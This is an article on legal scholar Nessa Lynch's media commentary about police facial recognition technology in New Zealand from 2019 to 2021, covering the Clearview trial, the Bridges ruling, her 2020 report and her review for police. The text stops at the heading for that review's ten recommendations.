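# Nessa Lynch's commentary on facial recognition and police surveillance in New Zealand media

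## Background and Lynch's first public arguments, 2019 to August 2020

Nessa Lynch is an Irish legal scholar whose fields are youth justice and the law of new technology. She worked at Victoria University of Wellington's Faculty of Law from 2008 to 2022. In her last years there, she became one of the academics New Zealand journalists consulted about facial recognition technology (FRT), software that turns an image of a face into measurements and compares them with stored faces. Most of her public comments are about its use by police. The media record consists of an essay, a few interviews and some reported remarks, mostly from 2019 to 2021 and mostly in The Spinoff (an online magazine), RNZ (the public broadcaster) and Newsroom (a news site).

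Lynch came to the subject from criminal justice. She took two law degrees at University College Cork, where she now holds a chair. The university also lists a doctorate from the University of Otago and a book on New Zealand youth justice, now in its third edition. She sat on the expert group that advised the Law Commission, the state body that reviews legislation, on DNA evidence law. That experience shows in her work on facial recognition, which often starts by comparing faces with older biometrics (measurable bodily features) such as DNA and fingerprints.

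In June 2019 Lynch began leading a research project on a legal and ethical framework for facial recognition technology in New Zealand. The New Zealand Law Foundation gave the project more than $50,000, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Facing up to the challenges of technology*. Her colleagues were Marcin Betkier from her faculty, Liz Campbell of Monash University and Joe Purshouse of the University of East Anglia. They planned to map how New Zealand organisations used the technology, examine the rights at stake and propose rules. The mapping came first because, Lynch said, "we don't really have a sense of how New Zealand is using it".

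In July 2019, a release on Scoop named Lynch as a member of the Data Ethics Advisory Group, which Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, had convened to help government departments use data in ways the public could trust. The terms of reference in Stats NZ's *Data Ethics Advisory Group* (2019) allowed the group to advise on projects but not to approve, direct or veto them. Stats NZ's *Meeting summaries (2019 - 2022)* record Lynch at four meetings between September 2019 and June 2020. The projects discussed were a population density product and an education equity index, and FRT was not on the agenda. In May 2020 the members also discussed whether their advice should be binding.

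### How the technology works

The English Court of Appeal described how facial recognition works in *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). An operator first assembles a watchlist of stored faces for the system to match. The software measures each face and records the measurements as a set of numbers called a biometric template. A camera then films people as they pass. The software finds and isolates each face in the footage, makes a template of it and compares it with the templates on the watchlist.

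Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more people on the watchlist but also causes more false alarms. Manufacturers usually suggest a value, but most systems let users change it.

Confirming one person's identity is much easier than searching a crowd. At an airport e-gate, the software makes a single comparison, between the traveller's face and the passport photograph. A search makes many comparisons, and each adds to the chance of error. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. If a watchlist holds 800 faces, each passer-by who isn't on it has roughly an 800 in a million chance, or 1 in 1,250, of setting off a false alert. A single search of a database of 2.8 billion faces would return about 2,800 false matches.

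The scale of a deployment matters too. South Wales Police, the force in the English case, set a limit of one false alert in 1,000. If that means one per 1,000 faces scanned, the force could have had about 500 false alerts in 2017 and 2018 without exceeding the limit, as it may have scanned about 500,000 faces in that time.

Police can use the software live or after the event. Live automated FRT checks everyone who passes a camera against a watchlist in real time, so nearly all the people it scans are of no interest to police. Retrospective FRT runs on stored footage or photographs, usually to identify a suspect. It starts from one person, but may compare that person's face with millions of others.

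### The October 2019 panel

Lynch's first reported remarks to a general audience on FRT came from a public panel she chaired in Wellington in October 2019. Victoria University of Wellington's *Automatic facial recognition technology* (2019) lists the speakers as Campbell, Purshouse, Rachel Dixon (then a deputy commissioner at the information regulator of the Australian state of Victoria) and Clare Garvie (of the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law in Washington).

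Newsroom published a write-up, which Victoria University of Wellington reposted. Lynch appears in it only to introduce the panel. She says the technology has "immense value in promoting societal interests such as efficiency and security", and adds that it "represents a threat to some of our individual interests, particularly privacy". In a second, shorter quotation, she describes the project's plan to assess existing regulation and possible new forms of it.

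Her guests made the stronger statements in the write-up. Garvie estimated that at least a quarter of the 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States had access to a face recognition system, mostly for investigations, and that almost no law governed its use. She described one case in which police arrested the person the software had ranked only 319th among the likely matches, and another in which officers had no usable picture of a suspect and ran a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson instead. Her centre wanted a moratorium until rules were in place. Purshouse agreed, citing British police trials of live face recognition. He said the trials had shown "minimal and uncertain" benefits, while the burden fell more heavily on poorer people, who rely more on public space.

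Dixon took a narrower position, recommending limited uses with clear governance and a way to contest results. She said e-gates work well because engineers can tune a fixed installation to its surroundings, which they cannot do for someone walking down a street. She also warned that people find it hard to believe a machine's match is wrong. Later events in the United States support her warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests there, as of March 2026, after mistaken matches.

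Newsroom's part of the record is this one write-up, which briefly quotes Lynch twice, and there is no known Newsroom article under her own name. The university's own story about the project gives slightly more detail on her views in 2019. There she adds freedom from discrimination to the interests at risk, compares FRT with DNA matching as a technology that "makes mistakes", and mentions a Dunedin supermarket that checked its camera footage against a list of shoplifters and misidentified someone. She does not join the call for a moratorium in either account.

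### The Clearview trial

In May 2020 a police trial of FRT became national news. RNZ's *Police trialled facial recognition tech without clearance* (2020) drew on documents the broadcaster had obtained under the Official Information Act. The police high tech crime unit had tried Clearview AI, an American search engine for faces with a database of about 2.8 billion faces copied from social media. John Edwards, the Privacy Commissioner, had not known of the trial. By his account, neither had Andrew Coster, the Police Commissioner. The trial ran in February and March, before Coster took office on 3 April.

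Two days later, RNZ's *Police searched for suspects in unapproved trial of facial recognition tech* (2020) reported that officers had run about 150 searches on photographs of police volunteers and about 30 on persons of interest, who included about five suspects. They got one match, for a person whose photograph had already appeared in the media. "We've proven Clearview didn't work," said Tom Fitzgerald, the national manager of criminal investigations. Andrew Chen, a researcher at the University of Auckland who later wrote a review for police with Lynch, was not surprised, because Clearview, an American company, drew largely on American sources.

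Whether the unit had broken any rules was less clear than the headlines suggested. The Independent Police Conduct Authority (IPCA), which oversees the police, recorded in *Use of emergent technologies* (2020) that an internal governance group had approved the trial. However, the unit did not have approval from the Police Executive, and nobody had consulted the Privacy Commissioner or the Government Chief Data Steward. Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues reported in *On facial recognition, police, and regulation of new technologies* that the Privacy Commissioner had confirmed to them that such consultation was good practice but not a formal requirement. They argued for a consistent and transparent approval process, and referred readers to Lynch's project.

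Lynch does not appear in RNZ's two reports. RNZ quoted one academic from her team, Betkier, who said that New Zealand's privacy laws gave no legal protection to people whose data Clearview used. Meanwhile, Coster ordered a review of the new technologies police were testing or using.

### The Spinoff essay

Lynch gave the fullest statement of her early position in *Facial recognition technology is here. New Zealand's law is nowhere near ready*, published in The Spinoff on 25 August 2020. The headline is blunter than anything in the text below it. Lynch (2020) begins with ordinary uses such as automated passport control, banking and social media, then turns to policing, where she builds her argument in four steps.

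Lynch starts by noting that police can capture a face at a distance, without the person's consent or even knowledge. Fingerprints and DNA are harder to take unnoticed, and legislation governs how police collect and match them, but there was generally no such legislation for faces.

Lynch also argues that the effect on people's rights varies greatly with the use. She describes a spectrum from a simple identity check on a person under arrest to live camera surveillance. A rule strict enough for live surveillance may therefore be needlessly strict for an identity check at a police station. This range of uses also helps explain why Lynch took the dangers seriously but did not want police to give up the technology altogether.

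The source of the comparison images also matters. Police might compare a face with images from their own databases or watchlists, other state agencies' databases, private companies, or the open internet. Clearview uses images from the open internet, so people who have never dealt with police can still appear in a search if a photograph of them is on social media.

Lynch also raises a concern, which she credits to her research collaborators, that live use in public places could have a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful protest or speech because they expect to be watched. The essay includes no measurement of this effect. Garvie had told the Wellington panel that American law enforcement agencies themselves recognised the risk, which gives the concern some support but does not show how many people were deterred.

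Lynch wrote that there was no evidence of widespread police use in New Zealand at that time, only a tender for an updated system and the small Clearview trial. RNZ had reported that same month on police links with the Japanese company NEC, as RNZ's *Blurred lines* (2020) noted in September. South Wales Police had used a version of NEC's NeoFace in the trial that led to Lynch's main example.

### The Bridges case

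Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, objected to two deployments of AFR Locate, a live facial recognition system. On 21 December 2017, South Wales Police parked a van with cameras in a busy shopping street for eight hours. Their watchlists included 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 suspects. The system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and officers made two arrests. On 27 March 2018, police trained the cameras on the entrance to a defence exhibition where Bridges was protesting. The system made one correct match that day, and officers made no arrests.

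Bridges was not on a watchlist. The system almost immediately deleted the face data of people who did not match, so police could not check whether it had ever scanned him, but they accepted for the purposes of the case that it had. He claimed that police had broken data protection law, neglected the duty of public bodies to consider equality, and interfered unlawfully with his private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

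He lost at first, in a High Court ruling on 4 September 2019, about three months after Lynch's project began. The court held that even a momentary scan engages Article 8, because it extracts private information. But the judges found that data protection legislation, a national code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies together gave the police a sufficient legal framework, and that the two deployments were proportionate. The university's 2019 story reported the defeat, and Lynch quoted the ruling's statement that "the algorithms of the law must keep pace with new and emerging technologies".

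The Court of Appeal reversed the result on 11 August 2020, two weeks before the essay, and Bridges won on three of his five grounds. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology.

The main one concerned discretion. Interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", so rules must limit officials' discretion. The judges found two gaps in the rules, which they called the "who question" and the "where question". One category on the watchlist was "persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. The documents also described where the force had used the system but did not specify where it could.

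The second successful ground followed from the first. Police had assumed in their data protection impact assessment that they were not infringing Article 8, so they had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights.

Bridges also won on equality. According to the press summary of the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the judges noted that there was no clear evidence that it was. Having an officer check every match did not excuse this failure, because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

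One of the two grounds that failed concerned a policy document under an Act that was not yet in force on the dates in question. The other was proportionality, on which the judges agreed with the High Court that the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges minor. Lynch reports this finding accurately, but it carries less weight than a reader of her essay might suppose, because the judges said they did not need to decide the point after finding the interference unlawful. They also weighed only the effect on Bridges on two particular days, and rejected the argument that they should add up the effects on everyone else the cameras scanned.

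The ruling supports Lynch's demand for clear rules on use, but it does not establish that those rules must come from a parliament. The judges accepted that a force's own published policies can count as law for this purpose. They rejected Bridges's analogy with an earlier case on fingerprints and DNA, in which the authorities had kept the records of people who were never convicted. They also rejected the police's comparison with ordinary photographs and CCTV, and placed live FRT somewhere between the two. Lynch acknowledges that the court declined to require specific legislation, and notes that British forces were refining their policies in response. The forces' later record gives some reason to doubt that policies are enough. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, found forces across the country rolling out the technology with "no obvious limits" on its use.

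### Whether a New Zealander could have sued

Lynch cautions New Zealand readers that Bridges could bring his case because of statutes "that do not have direct equivalence in this jurisdiction". The British half of this claim can be confirmed. He won under the Human Rights Act 1998, which gives effect to Article 8, the section of the Data Protection Act 2018 that requires an impact assessment, and the section of the Equality Act 2010 that requires public bodies to consider discrimination in advance.

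New Zealand law in August 2020 had partial counterparts. The New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 protects people against unreasonable search and seizure but contains no general right to private life. Limits on the rights in the Act must be "prescribed by law", a test much like the one South Wales Police failed, but a claimant must first show that a scan limits one of those rights. The Privacy Act 1993 set principles for collecting personal information, which people could enforce mainly by complaining to the Privacy Commissioner and then going to a tribunal. It did not require police to write an impact assessment. The Human Rights Act 1993 covered discrimination by public bodies, but those bodies had no general duty to investigate possible bias beforehand.

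A New Zealander in Bridges's position could therefore have argued, perhaps, that the scan was an unreasonable search. But the three grounds Bridges won on would have been missing or harder to establish. Lynch's inference holds if one reads "direct equivalence" strictly. She does not write that people had no remedy at all, which would be an overstatement.

New Zealand did have a new set of voluntary principles, the Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020). Jones reports in *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* that more than 20 agencies had signed by the Charter's launch in July. Signatories rate each use of an algorithm by how likely it is to cause unintended harm and how serious that harm would be, and they must apply the Charter when the rating is high. Their promises include explaining how algorithms inform their decisions, managing bias and maintaining human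 oversight.

Lynch objected that police had not yet signed the Charter, and that it was unclear how an individual could question improper use and obtain redress. Signatories do undertake to name a contact for public inquiries and to provide a channel for challenging or appealing decisions, but each agency runs its own channel, and the Charter contains no penalty for failing to provide one. A person whom live FRT scans and then discards also receives no decision to appeal against, and may never learn of the scan. By 29 September, police had adopted new rules and signed a charter agreement, as 1News reported in *Police commit to new rules after unauthorised trial of facial recognition technology* (2020).

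Lynch mentions in the essay that campaigners wanted a ban, but she asks instead for a legal and regulatory framework and a clear policy on use. She also suggests a wider look at biometrics in policing, since the Law Commission was about to report on DNA and her own group would publish its findings on facial recognition later in the year.

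## The 2020 report and the RNZ interviews, December 2020

Lynch's research group released its findings on 4 December 2020. *Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand* (Lynch, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the uses of the technology there, examined how existing law applied to them and made 15 recommendations. The law faculty in Wellington and the Law Foundation supported the project.

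Lynch and her co-authors are lawyers, and they worked mainly from legal analysis, published research and interviews, without testing any software. In October 2019, the month of the public panel, they also held a workshop with police, the Privacy Commissioner, the Law Commission, other agencies and businesses. Much of their information about police came from documents that journalists had obtained under the Official Information Act and passed on to them. They saw this as a problem in itself, writing that the extent of the state's use of FRT had come to light only because journalists and academics had investigated it.

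### Ranking the uses

Lynch and her co-authors divided the spectrum of uses from her August essay into three levels of risk.

Lower-risk uses typically compare only two images. People opt in, they have another way to get the same service, and little depends on the result. The risk is medium when agencies share images with each other, when people can hardly avoid taking part, or when private suppliers are involved. High-risk uses include those that could identify someone in criminal proceedings, scan people en masse or track individuals. Systems that analyse mood, run without human involvement or leave a private supplier in complete control are also high-risk.

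The risk levels overlap. The report lists a face comparison required for a passport as an example of medium risk, yet it treats being compulsory for a state service as a mark of high risk. It gives no scores or weights that would settle such a case. The scheme is clearer at the extremes, as was Lynch when she spoke to a business magazine after the release. She said in management.co.nz's *The rise and rise of facial recognition technology* that some voluntary uses could be acceptable, but "broad-based surveillance is not".

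### The main recommendations

Eight of the recommendations apply to FRT in general and seven to policing. The new Privacy Act, in force from 1 December 2020, gave all personal information the same level of protection. The report proposed a special category with stricter safeguards for biometric information, as in European Union law. It also suggested that the Privacy Commissioner issue a code of practice for biometrics, which the Act already allowed. Agencies planning a high-risk use would have to assess its effects on individuals and society, and publish at least a summary.

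A biometrics commissioner would oversee how state agencies collect, keep, use and destroy biometric information. Scotland had just created such an office. The authors asked the Government only to consider one, and thought the Privacy Commissioner's office might take on the role. They wanted the commissioner to check that police destroy photographs of people they decide not to prosecute or whom a court acquits. The Policing Act 2008 requires police to do this, but nobody independent was checking that they did.

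The call for a moratorium on live police use was firmer, and it was a change in Lynch's public position. In 2019 and in the August essay, she had asked for rules but not a halt. In Victoria University of Wellington's *Research raises human rights concerns as facial recognition technology use expands*, she said, "We ask there to be an immediate moratorium".

The 2020 report recommended a moratorium rather than a ban, and it set out conditions under which the state might one day use FRT in public places. Such use would require a serious crime, a specific location, reasonable suspicion, and independent oversight or authorisation. Reasonable suspicion could apply only to people on the watchlist, so that condition would limit whom police could look for but not how many bystanders they scanned.

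The authors accepted that police could continue using retrospective FRT, but suggested that officers should have reasonable suspicion before running a comparison. They were also uneasy about the images police could search. The police system held around two million, including about 250,000 of firearms licence holders, who had supplied their photographs to get a licence. The authors asked police to review whether the licence holders' photographs belonged in a database with those of convicted people.

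They also opposed general searches of the passport and driver licence databases. Police had made about 258,000 queries to Immigration New Zealand's system in less than a year, but the authors could not find out how many involved photographs.

### The police systems

RNZ's *'Regulation gap' for facial recognition technology, law expert says* (2020) reported that the researchers considered four police systems high-risk: BriefCam, NewX, Cellebrite and ABIS. In the 2020 report, Lynch and colleagues listed the four but did not rate any of them. They wrote that police systems ranged from lower-risk ones, which search legally obtained evidence, to ones that could carry out mass surveillance.

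Two of the four, NewX and Cellebrite, seem to belong nearer the lower end. NewX searches copies of computers for faces, guns and tattoos, according to New Zealand Police's *Assurance review of emergent technologies* (2020), the stocktake that followed the Clearview trial. Cellebrite extracts data from seized phones, and police said they had not used its facial recognition feature.

Lynch discussed phone extraction three days after the release, in RNZ's *Police using technology riddled with controversy overseas* (2020). She doubted that search and surveillance law had caught up with the amount of data people carry on their phones. Adding facial recognition to that data, she said, "gives a huge picture of my associates and my life". Police said they used Cellebrite only on lawfully seized phones, but RNZ noted that in 2014 they had used it on a phone from the home of the journalist Nicky Hager,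 after a search that was later ruled illegal.

BriefCam searches CCTV footage for a known face or vehicle. New Zealand Police estimated that it would cut the time to analyse three months of footage from six weeks to two hours. They told RNZ that their version could not take live feeds, that only a few forensic staff ran it, and that it protected privacy better than a manual search because it skipped irrelevant footage. That may be true of a single search, but police can run a two-hour search far more often than a six-week one. Lynch and colleagues warned that searching large amounts of footage could let police piece together a person's movements.

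Police were buying an upgrade to ABIS, their image database and matching software, from the American company Dataworks Plus. The upgrade, ABIS 2, would use NEC's NeoFace as its matching software. RNZ reported in *Police setting up $9m facial recognition system* (2020) that the 2018 tender required the system to import CCTV feeds and to search "dynamically in real time". Neither requirement necessarily means live matching of faces in a crowd, but NEC promotes NeoFace for that use. Police said they would use the system only to compare still images, and that any wider use would need approval from their executive.

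RNZ's *Audit reveals new tech tools in police's digital armoury* (2020) reported that police did not complete the privacy assessment until October 2020, months after they had signed the contract. Lynch and colleagues found that the assessment still treated the Welsh police trial in the Bridges case as compatible with human rights, although the Court of Appeal had ruled against the force in August.

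### What Lynch told RNZ on 4 December

"The infrastructure and the framework for mass surveillance does exist," Lynch told RNZ. She said police seemed to be using it "in a relatively restrained manner at present", but "we don't actually know and we don't actually have a regulatory framework". As in her essay, she contrasted DNA and fingerprints with facial images, which she said were "very much in a regulation gap at the moment".

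Lynch's claim about infrastructure concerns what the state could do. A government contractor managed the passport photographs of 4.5 million people, and police had access to thousands of public cameras and were buying software capable of live matching. Combining these into a mass surveillance system would have taken further decisions. Police told RNZ that officers could view passport photographs on their phones but could not run matching software on them. Auckland Transport, which had more than 3,000 of the cameras, told RNZ that none of them ran facial recognition.

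Lynch based her impression of police restraint on her group's discussions and investigation. Police judged themselves similarly in the stocktake, calling their use of new technology "reasonably conservative and carefully thought-through". Outsiders had little means of checking either judgement, so Lynch put little weight on hers.

The regulation gap was only partial. The Policing Act covers photographs of people in custody, and Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that its limits on keeping those photographs are tighter than in some other countries. Purshouse, the British member of the group, told RNZ that New Zealand also had better constraints on watchlists than the United Kingdom. The law lacked specific rules on matching, such as when police could run a comparison and which images they could search, and on faces captured at a distance.

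The headline of RNZ's Morning Report item, *State surveillance systems too powerful* (2020), was stronger than anything RNZ quoted from Lynch. The item attributed that view to "a Wellington researcher", and the main article opened with a similar warning, but none of her quotations in either piece contains the words "too powerful". It is fair to say she thought the systems lacked controls, but "too powerful" suggests that the technology itself had gone too far. Most of the recommendations concern the rules around the technology, and the headline does not reflect her remark about police restraint.

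RNZ also changed the meaning of a sentence from the 2020 report. The report said that no regulatory framework could win public confidence without "a detailed appraisal of the benefits" of state surveillance and an understanding of the ethical issues. RNZ's article changed the condition to "without major intervention". *Big Brother is watching but how much is too much?* (Picken, 2020), a regional newspaper column, repeated RNZ's version alongside accurate quotations from Lynch's August essay.

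### If the policy changed

Lynch responded to assurances about current practice by saying that it could change. She told RNZ that the infrastructure was there, and asked whom the state might use it against if there were "bad actors or a change of government policy or change of police policy".

A month earlier, Deputy Commissioner Jevon McSkimming had responded to Lynch's comment to RNZ that there was "probably very little to stop the police" from adopting live FRT. He said "it's quite clear from our Commissioner that we won't be doing it". His answer unintentionally illustrated her point, because the assurance would last only as long as the Commissioner held to it.

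A statute would not be a complete safeguard either, because New Zealand has no supreme bill of rights. Lynch and colleagues point out that a bare majority in Parliament can override the country's rights legislation. Still, a government would have to change a statute in public, whereas police could drop an internal policy without telling anyone.

Lynch was also concerned about the role of private companies in state systems. In 2018 the Department of Internal Affairs signed a ten-year contract for passport processing with the New Zealand subsidiary of DXC Technology, an American company. Other public agencies could join the contract, as could private organisations with approval. Joining spared them the cost of buying their own system and the publicity of a tender. Lynch told RNZ that where the Government required people to provide a facial image for a service and a private supplier ran the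 system, "we need to be very transparent around the laws and the regulations".

Lynch and colleagues also warned that companies might run FRT on ostensibly public land and share the matches with state agencies, which could let both avoid rules written for the state. They did not cite a New Zealand case of this.

### The replies

Police repeated that they did not use live FRT. Mark Evans, a deputy chief executive, told RNZ that police would welcome "robust public debate" and a legal and ethical framework. Police planned to publish a report on new technology every three months and appoint an expert panel. Evans would not comment on legislation, so he did not answer Lynch's main complaint.

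Louise Taylor, a lawyer and deputy chair of the AI Forum, an industry body, warned against over-regulating technology in general, because some uses of facial recognition were beneficial. Like Lynch, though, she saw gaps in the law, and she wanted rules for particular uses that could cause harm, such as policing and criminal justice.

John Edwards, the Privacy Commissioner, raised a more serious challenge in RNZ's *Facial recognition regulations will be reviewed* (2020), saying that existing law already covered biometric data. Under the new Privacy Act he could issue a compliance notice against, for example, a system that collected a disproportionate amount of information. He worried more about private companies, which could now buy the technology easily and might use it without proper assessment.

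Lynch had told RNZ in November that the teeth in the privacy system were "quite hollow", because individuals had few ways to bring complaints. Edwards's new power as Commissioner did not remove that difficulty, because he could act only against systems he knew about, and nobody had told him about the Clearview trial. He conceded that a more explicit framework would help.

David Clark, the Minister for the Digital Economy and Communications, promised to seek advice on whether the safeguards were sufficient. Officials seem to have prepared some that month, since Scott's Official Information Act request, *Reports received about Data Ethics Advisory Group, Algorithm Charter, etc*, asked for a December 2020 briefing to Clark on options for "trust and confidence in facial recognition technology".

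Golriz Ghahraman of the Greens wanted the Government to consider all 15 of the report's recommendations, and told RNZ that facial recognition was far less accurate than DNA. Melissa Lee of National said the country already had a privacy framework and did not need many more rules "until technology lands", although Internal Affairs had by then been using facial recognition on passports for eight years.

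### Māori concerns about facial data

Caleb Moses, a data scientist and member of the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga, told RNZ that little was known about how the algorithms would treat faces with moko, traditional Māori tattoos. He also objected to how agencies stored and used the images. He said that facial data is tapu (sacred) and that ideally Māori would own it.

Lynch and colleagues also warned that even if the software worked equally well on every face, searches of police databases would fall disproportionately on Māori, who are over-represented in arrests and convictions and so in the databases. They found little sign in police documents that anyone had considered this, or the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. They wanted Māori representation in the oversight of police images, and statistics on the ethnicity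 of the people in them.

Lynch similarly told RNZ on 7 December that facial recognition was "not evil" and that its effect depended on the person, but that vulnerable people would "bear the brunt of surveillance". She added that the people designing the systems were not a diverse group and had consulted little with Māori.

### Police photographs of young Māori

Two weeks later, Lynch commented on police taking photographs of people in person. RNZ's *Questions raised after police officers stop youths to take their photos* (2020) reported on 21 December that officers in Wairarapa, north-east of Wellington, had been stopping young Māori on the street to photograph them. One mother said that two years earlier, officers had approached her 15-year-old son as he walked home in Masterton and told him they would take him to the station if he refused to be photographed. John-James Carberry, a politics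 lecturer, said police had photographed a 14-year-old relative of his, and that many other families had responded when he wrote about it on Facebook.

Police admitted that three photographs, all of young Māori, were unlawful. Police had found the photographs in a review in August and destroyed them. District commander Corrie Parnell said officers had been investigating a series of car thefts and denied that they were profiling Māori. In RNZ's *Police urged to conduct national review after photos illegally taken* (2020), Mike Kawana, a spokesperson for the iwi (tribe) Rangitāne, called the practice "clearly racism" and asked for a national review. On 23 December, the IPCA (2020) announced that police would refer the matter to it.

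Police said they had taken all the other photographs under section 214 of the Oranga Tamariki Act 1989, which covers arresting a child or young person without a warrant. It is hard to see how that section could apply to a boy whom officers photographed and then let walk on. The power in the Policing Act applies to people in custody. Police might have relied on consent, but Michael Bott, a human rights lawyer, told RNZ that there is an element of coercion when a uniformed officer asks a young person for something.

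RNZ consulted Lynch as an expert in youth justice. She said there was a regulation gap in privacy and surveillance law and that the rules for police needed tightening. RNZ did not say whether any of the photographs had gone into ABIS, but the 2020 report had recommended that police consider whether to keep images of children at all. Lynch objected to police stopping young people to photograph them, whatever the law allowed. "It's not good practice I should think," she said, because it stigmatised them.

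## The review for New Zealand Police, April 2021 to May 2022

In March 2021, police photographs of young Māori were still in the news. RNZ had found that officers had stopped and photographed young people from seven families, and the Māori Party wanted a royal commission on racial profiling. Police Commissioner Andrew Coster denied that police were using facial recognition to profile young Māori. Lynch discussed the technology on an evening radio programme on 11 March, according to RNZ's *New Zealand's use of facial recognition technology* (2021). Five weeks later, she was working on a review of the technology for police.

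Police announced on 14 April that Lynch and Andrew Chen would spend six months studying how officers used FRT and how they might use it in future. Chen had a doctorate in computer systems engineering and had researched tracking people by camera. In New Zealand Police's *Police engages experts to better understand facial recognition technology* (2021), Lynch said the pace of technological change had "outstripped law and regulation". Chen said people often saw a trade-off between public safety and privacy, and he hoped to find a way to support both.

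*Facial Recognition Technology* (Lynch and Chen, 2021) reproduced the review's terms of reference. Police asked for advice on which uses were safe and appropriate, on operational advantages, and on effects on rights. One item was "discussing and dispelling myths around nationwide live surveillance", which assumed that some beliefs about such surveillance were false before anyone had checked them.

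Lynch defended the arrangement two days after the announcement. "We are two well-known independent researchers," she told RNZ (2021), adding that they would tell the public if they found anything worrying. She accepted that confidentiality would limit what they could disclose, but said the intention was to publish the report.

In June 2021 Lynch gave a public lecture with Neil Dodgson, a professor in Victoria University of Wellington's engineering and computer science school. The university's *Facial recognition technology* (2021) lists the lecture's topics as current and future uses, benefits and risks. There is no known transcript, so the lecture adds nothing to the record of her views.

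### Interviews and method

Lynch and Chen interviewed staff in 12 parts of the police, including criminal investigations, the High Tech Crime Group and the legal and privacy teams. They asked everyone a standard set of questions, including how accurate a system had to be before staff would rely on it and which risks worried them. They also met Auror and Safer Cities, which connect police to cameras that businesses and communities own.

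The reviewers said police gave them "unfettered access" to relevant staff and documents. In 2020, Lynch's group had relied heavily on papers that journalists had obtained. The reviewers still depended on what staff told them, and they did not test any software. Interviewees checked a draft for accuracy, and police's expert panel and a group of outside stakeholders also commented on it.

Both reviewers declared other roles. Lynch was interim chair of the Data Ethics Advisory Group and chaired an advisory group on a queue-counting trial at Wellington Airport, which used facial recognition to tell passengers from staff. Chen belonged to the Privacy Foundation and sat on a data science review board at Immigration New Zealand. Lynch did the review as a university academic and later went to work for police.

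### What police were using

Lynch and Chen found no evidence that police were using live automated FRT or formally planning to. Police said they owned no cameras in public places, apart from security cameras at their own premises, and relied on feeds from other owners. After interviewing organisations that supplied feeds, the reviewers were satisfied that police could not run FRT on those connections. Some camera owners might have been running it themselves, but the reviewers did not evaluate those networks, so their finding covers only police use.

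Lynch and Chen found that police had retrospective FRT, which could search stored footage for a face, but had made little use of it. Staff told them that investigators treated it as a last resort and looked for other evidence, such as fingerprints, before acting on a match. Lynch and Chen's finding differed from that of the consultancy Taylor Fry, which had reported in June 2021 that police were not using facial recognition in BriefCam, the software for searching CCTV footage.

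The upgrade of the police image database, ABIS 2, was running late. Police planned to let only five trained examiners run searches and to cap the possible matches per search, perhaps at 20. Examiners would search the photographs of firearms licence holders only when a firearm was involved. This partly addressed the objection in the 2020 report, though police had not finalised the rules.

Police had less control over the photographs officers took on their phones. Police could not inspect the phones' camera rolls centrally, and some officers emailed pictures to themselves because the reporting app limited how many they could submit. No approved police software could search the faces on those phones. The reviewers were more concerned that police might later merge their separate collections of images, which would expose many more people to a search.

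### The case against live use

Lynch and Chen found little peer-reviewed research on whether FRT helped police achieve their aims. Reports of successful arrests were mostly anecdotal, and it was often unclear whether the arrests had resulted from other leads. This lack of evidence does not prove that the technology fails. The reviewers said it was up to police to identify a clear problem before proposing live use.

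Accuracy was a greater concern for live use because the cameras scan everyone who passes. People in a street may be looking away, wearing hats or standing in poor light. Officers also have to decide quickly whether to stop someone after an alert, so they have less time to check the match than with stored footage.

A hypothetical example, not Lynch's, shows why even a low error rate can be a problem. Suppose 20,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises four of the five, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It produces four correct alerts and about 20 false ones, so about five out of six alerts are wrong. The software would have to wrongly flag only one person in 5,000 for even half of its alerts to be correct.

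The result depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If there were 100, the same software would produce about 80 correct alerts and 20 false ones. In Cardiff in December 2017, eight of the ten matches were right, so false alerts do not always outnumber correct ones in practice.

Lynch and Chen expected live facial recognition to affect Māori most, partly because Māori were over-represented in police records. Māori were about 16% of the population but 38% of the people police took action against and 51% of prisoners. They also thought the software was likely to make more mistakes on Māori faces. They found no study that had tested this, so they relied on overseas results and on tests the Department of Internal Affairs had mentioned, in which the software more often failed to match people with medium skin tones. However, a system that misses more matches for a group does not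 necessarily raise more false alerts about them.

The reviewers wrote that if engineers removed the bias from the software, the harm might shift "from bias and inequity towards oversurveillance".

The review repeated Lynch's earlier warning about a chilling effect on protest and extended it to children, citing the School Strike for Climate as an example of young people using public space for politics. It did not measure how many people would stay away. The closest it came to evidence of changed behaviour was from Britain, where football fans still attended matches but covered their faces or held up signs to object to the cameras.

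Several police interviewees doubted that the public would accept live FRT, and some feared that a backlash could spread to ordinary CCTV. Lynch and Chen concluded that live use was "contrary to the principle of policing by consent", which is firmer than their evidence supports. Surveys they cited from the United States, Britain and Australia found most people comfortable with police or government use of FRT for law enforcement, although most also wanted rules. Lynch and Chen found no survey specifically on police FRT in New Zealand. Some interviewees argued that police could lose public confidence by failing to use safe technology, and several cited the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks as a reason to use FRT.

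Courts had not decided whether live scanning of faces in public is a search under the Bill of Rights Act. In *Lorigan v R* (2012), New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that filming what any passer-by could see was not a search, but that filming with a night-vision camera was, because it captured what the naked eye could not. The court still found the night-vision filming lawful. Lynch and Chen thought FRT might count as a search for a similar reason, and that the protections of the Search and Surveillance Act 2012 would then apply. The comparison is open to dispute, since FRT analyses a face that anyone can see. The reviewers advised police to get a legal opinion before any decision on live use.

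### The ten recommendations

Lynch and Chen made ten recommendations, all addressed to police:

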